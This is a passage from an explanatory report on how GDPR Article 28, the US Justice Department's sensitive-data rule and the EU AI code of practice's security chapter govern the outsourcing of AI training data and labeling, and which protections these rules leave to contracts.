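The EDPB notes that contracts also can't override the law. Under Article 28, if European law requires a supplier to use the data in some other way, the supplier must tell the developer first, unless that law forbids the notice on important grounds of public interest. For data sent outside Europe, the EDPB considers it unlikely that a general exception for government orders would be enough by itself. The parties are supposed to consider the laws of the supplier's country before they sign.

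### The American rule on sensitive data

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 28, but the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule behind the Data Security Program, restricts some outsourcing. It applies to six "countries of concern", which CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule took effect in April 2025 and was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

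The rule bans selling Americans' sensitive data in bulk to those countries, but it treats hiring a company there to work on such data as a "restricted transaction". This is legal only if the American company meets security requirements set by the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the company can't substitute protections of its own choosing. For example, a developer would have to meet these requirements to hire a firm in China to label recordings of 50,000 Americans' faces, because the rule's threshold for biometric data is 1,000 people.

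One of the rule's worked examples, in CustomsMobile's *28 CFR 202.210* (2025), describes a company that protects the data itself to reduce the risk that its vendor could see it. Such protections can work for a vendor that stores encrypted files, but annotators have to see a face to label it. A developer may therefore find it very hard to have faces labeled legally in China.

The US Justice Department's data security rule applies even to anonymized or encrypted data, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's New Data Security Program*. The EU's GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so a file could be exempt from the GDPR and still fall under the US rule.

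Since October 6, 2025, companies that engage in restricted transactions have also had to conduct due diligence and audits, keep records and submit reports (Cooley's *October 6 Compliance Deadline for DOJ's Data Security Program* (2025)). Mondaq describes the audit as independent and annual. It is mandatory, unlike a contractual audit right, which the customer may choose not to use.

The rule also requires one contract term for sales to companies in other foreign countries. An American supplier that licenses a large collection of health records to a French developer must forbid the developer to pass them on to a country of concern, and must report known or suspected violations to the Justice Department. The department offers sample wording but lets companies write their own, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The department also expects sellers to check their customers and not leave the responsibility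 entirely to them.

If a Chinese developer sends an American supplier personal data that the developer already holds, the rule doesn't cover the supplier's work, because the developer gains no new access to the data.

A hidden North Korean annotator is a harder case. The rule penalizes companies that knew, or reasonably should have known, whom they were dealing with. A supplier would probably have a defense if it had carefully checked a stolen identity, but might not if it had ignored several warning signs.

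### The European code of practice for AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for makers of the most capable models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter. The Act still requires developers that don't sign to provide adequate cybersecurity, but they can choose other ways to show that they comply.

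The security part of the chapter is mainly about stopping people from stealing or releasing a model's weights. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. This might include an engineer from an environment supplier who works on the developer's own machines, but not an annotator who only reads the model's answers. The chapter also calls for checking training data for signs of tampering, but it doesn't specify how many items to check or how many tampered items a developer may miss.

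Article 28, the American rule and the code's security chapter leave most of the trade in training data to private contracts. None of them requires a supplier to keep one customer's rubric from another, or to tell a developer that its instruction manual has been lost, if the document contains no personal data. They also don't set a minimum accuracy for labels, require suppliers to have their RL environments scanned for malware, or require developers to tell the public which suppliers they use. A developer that wants any of these protections from a supplier has to negotiate for them and then check that the supplier complies.
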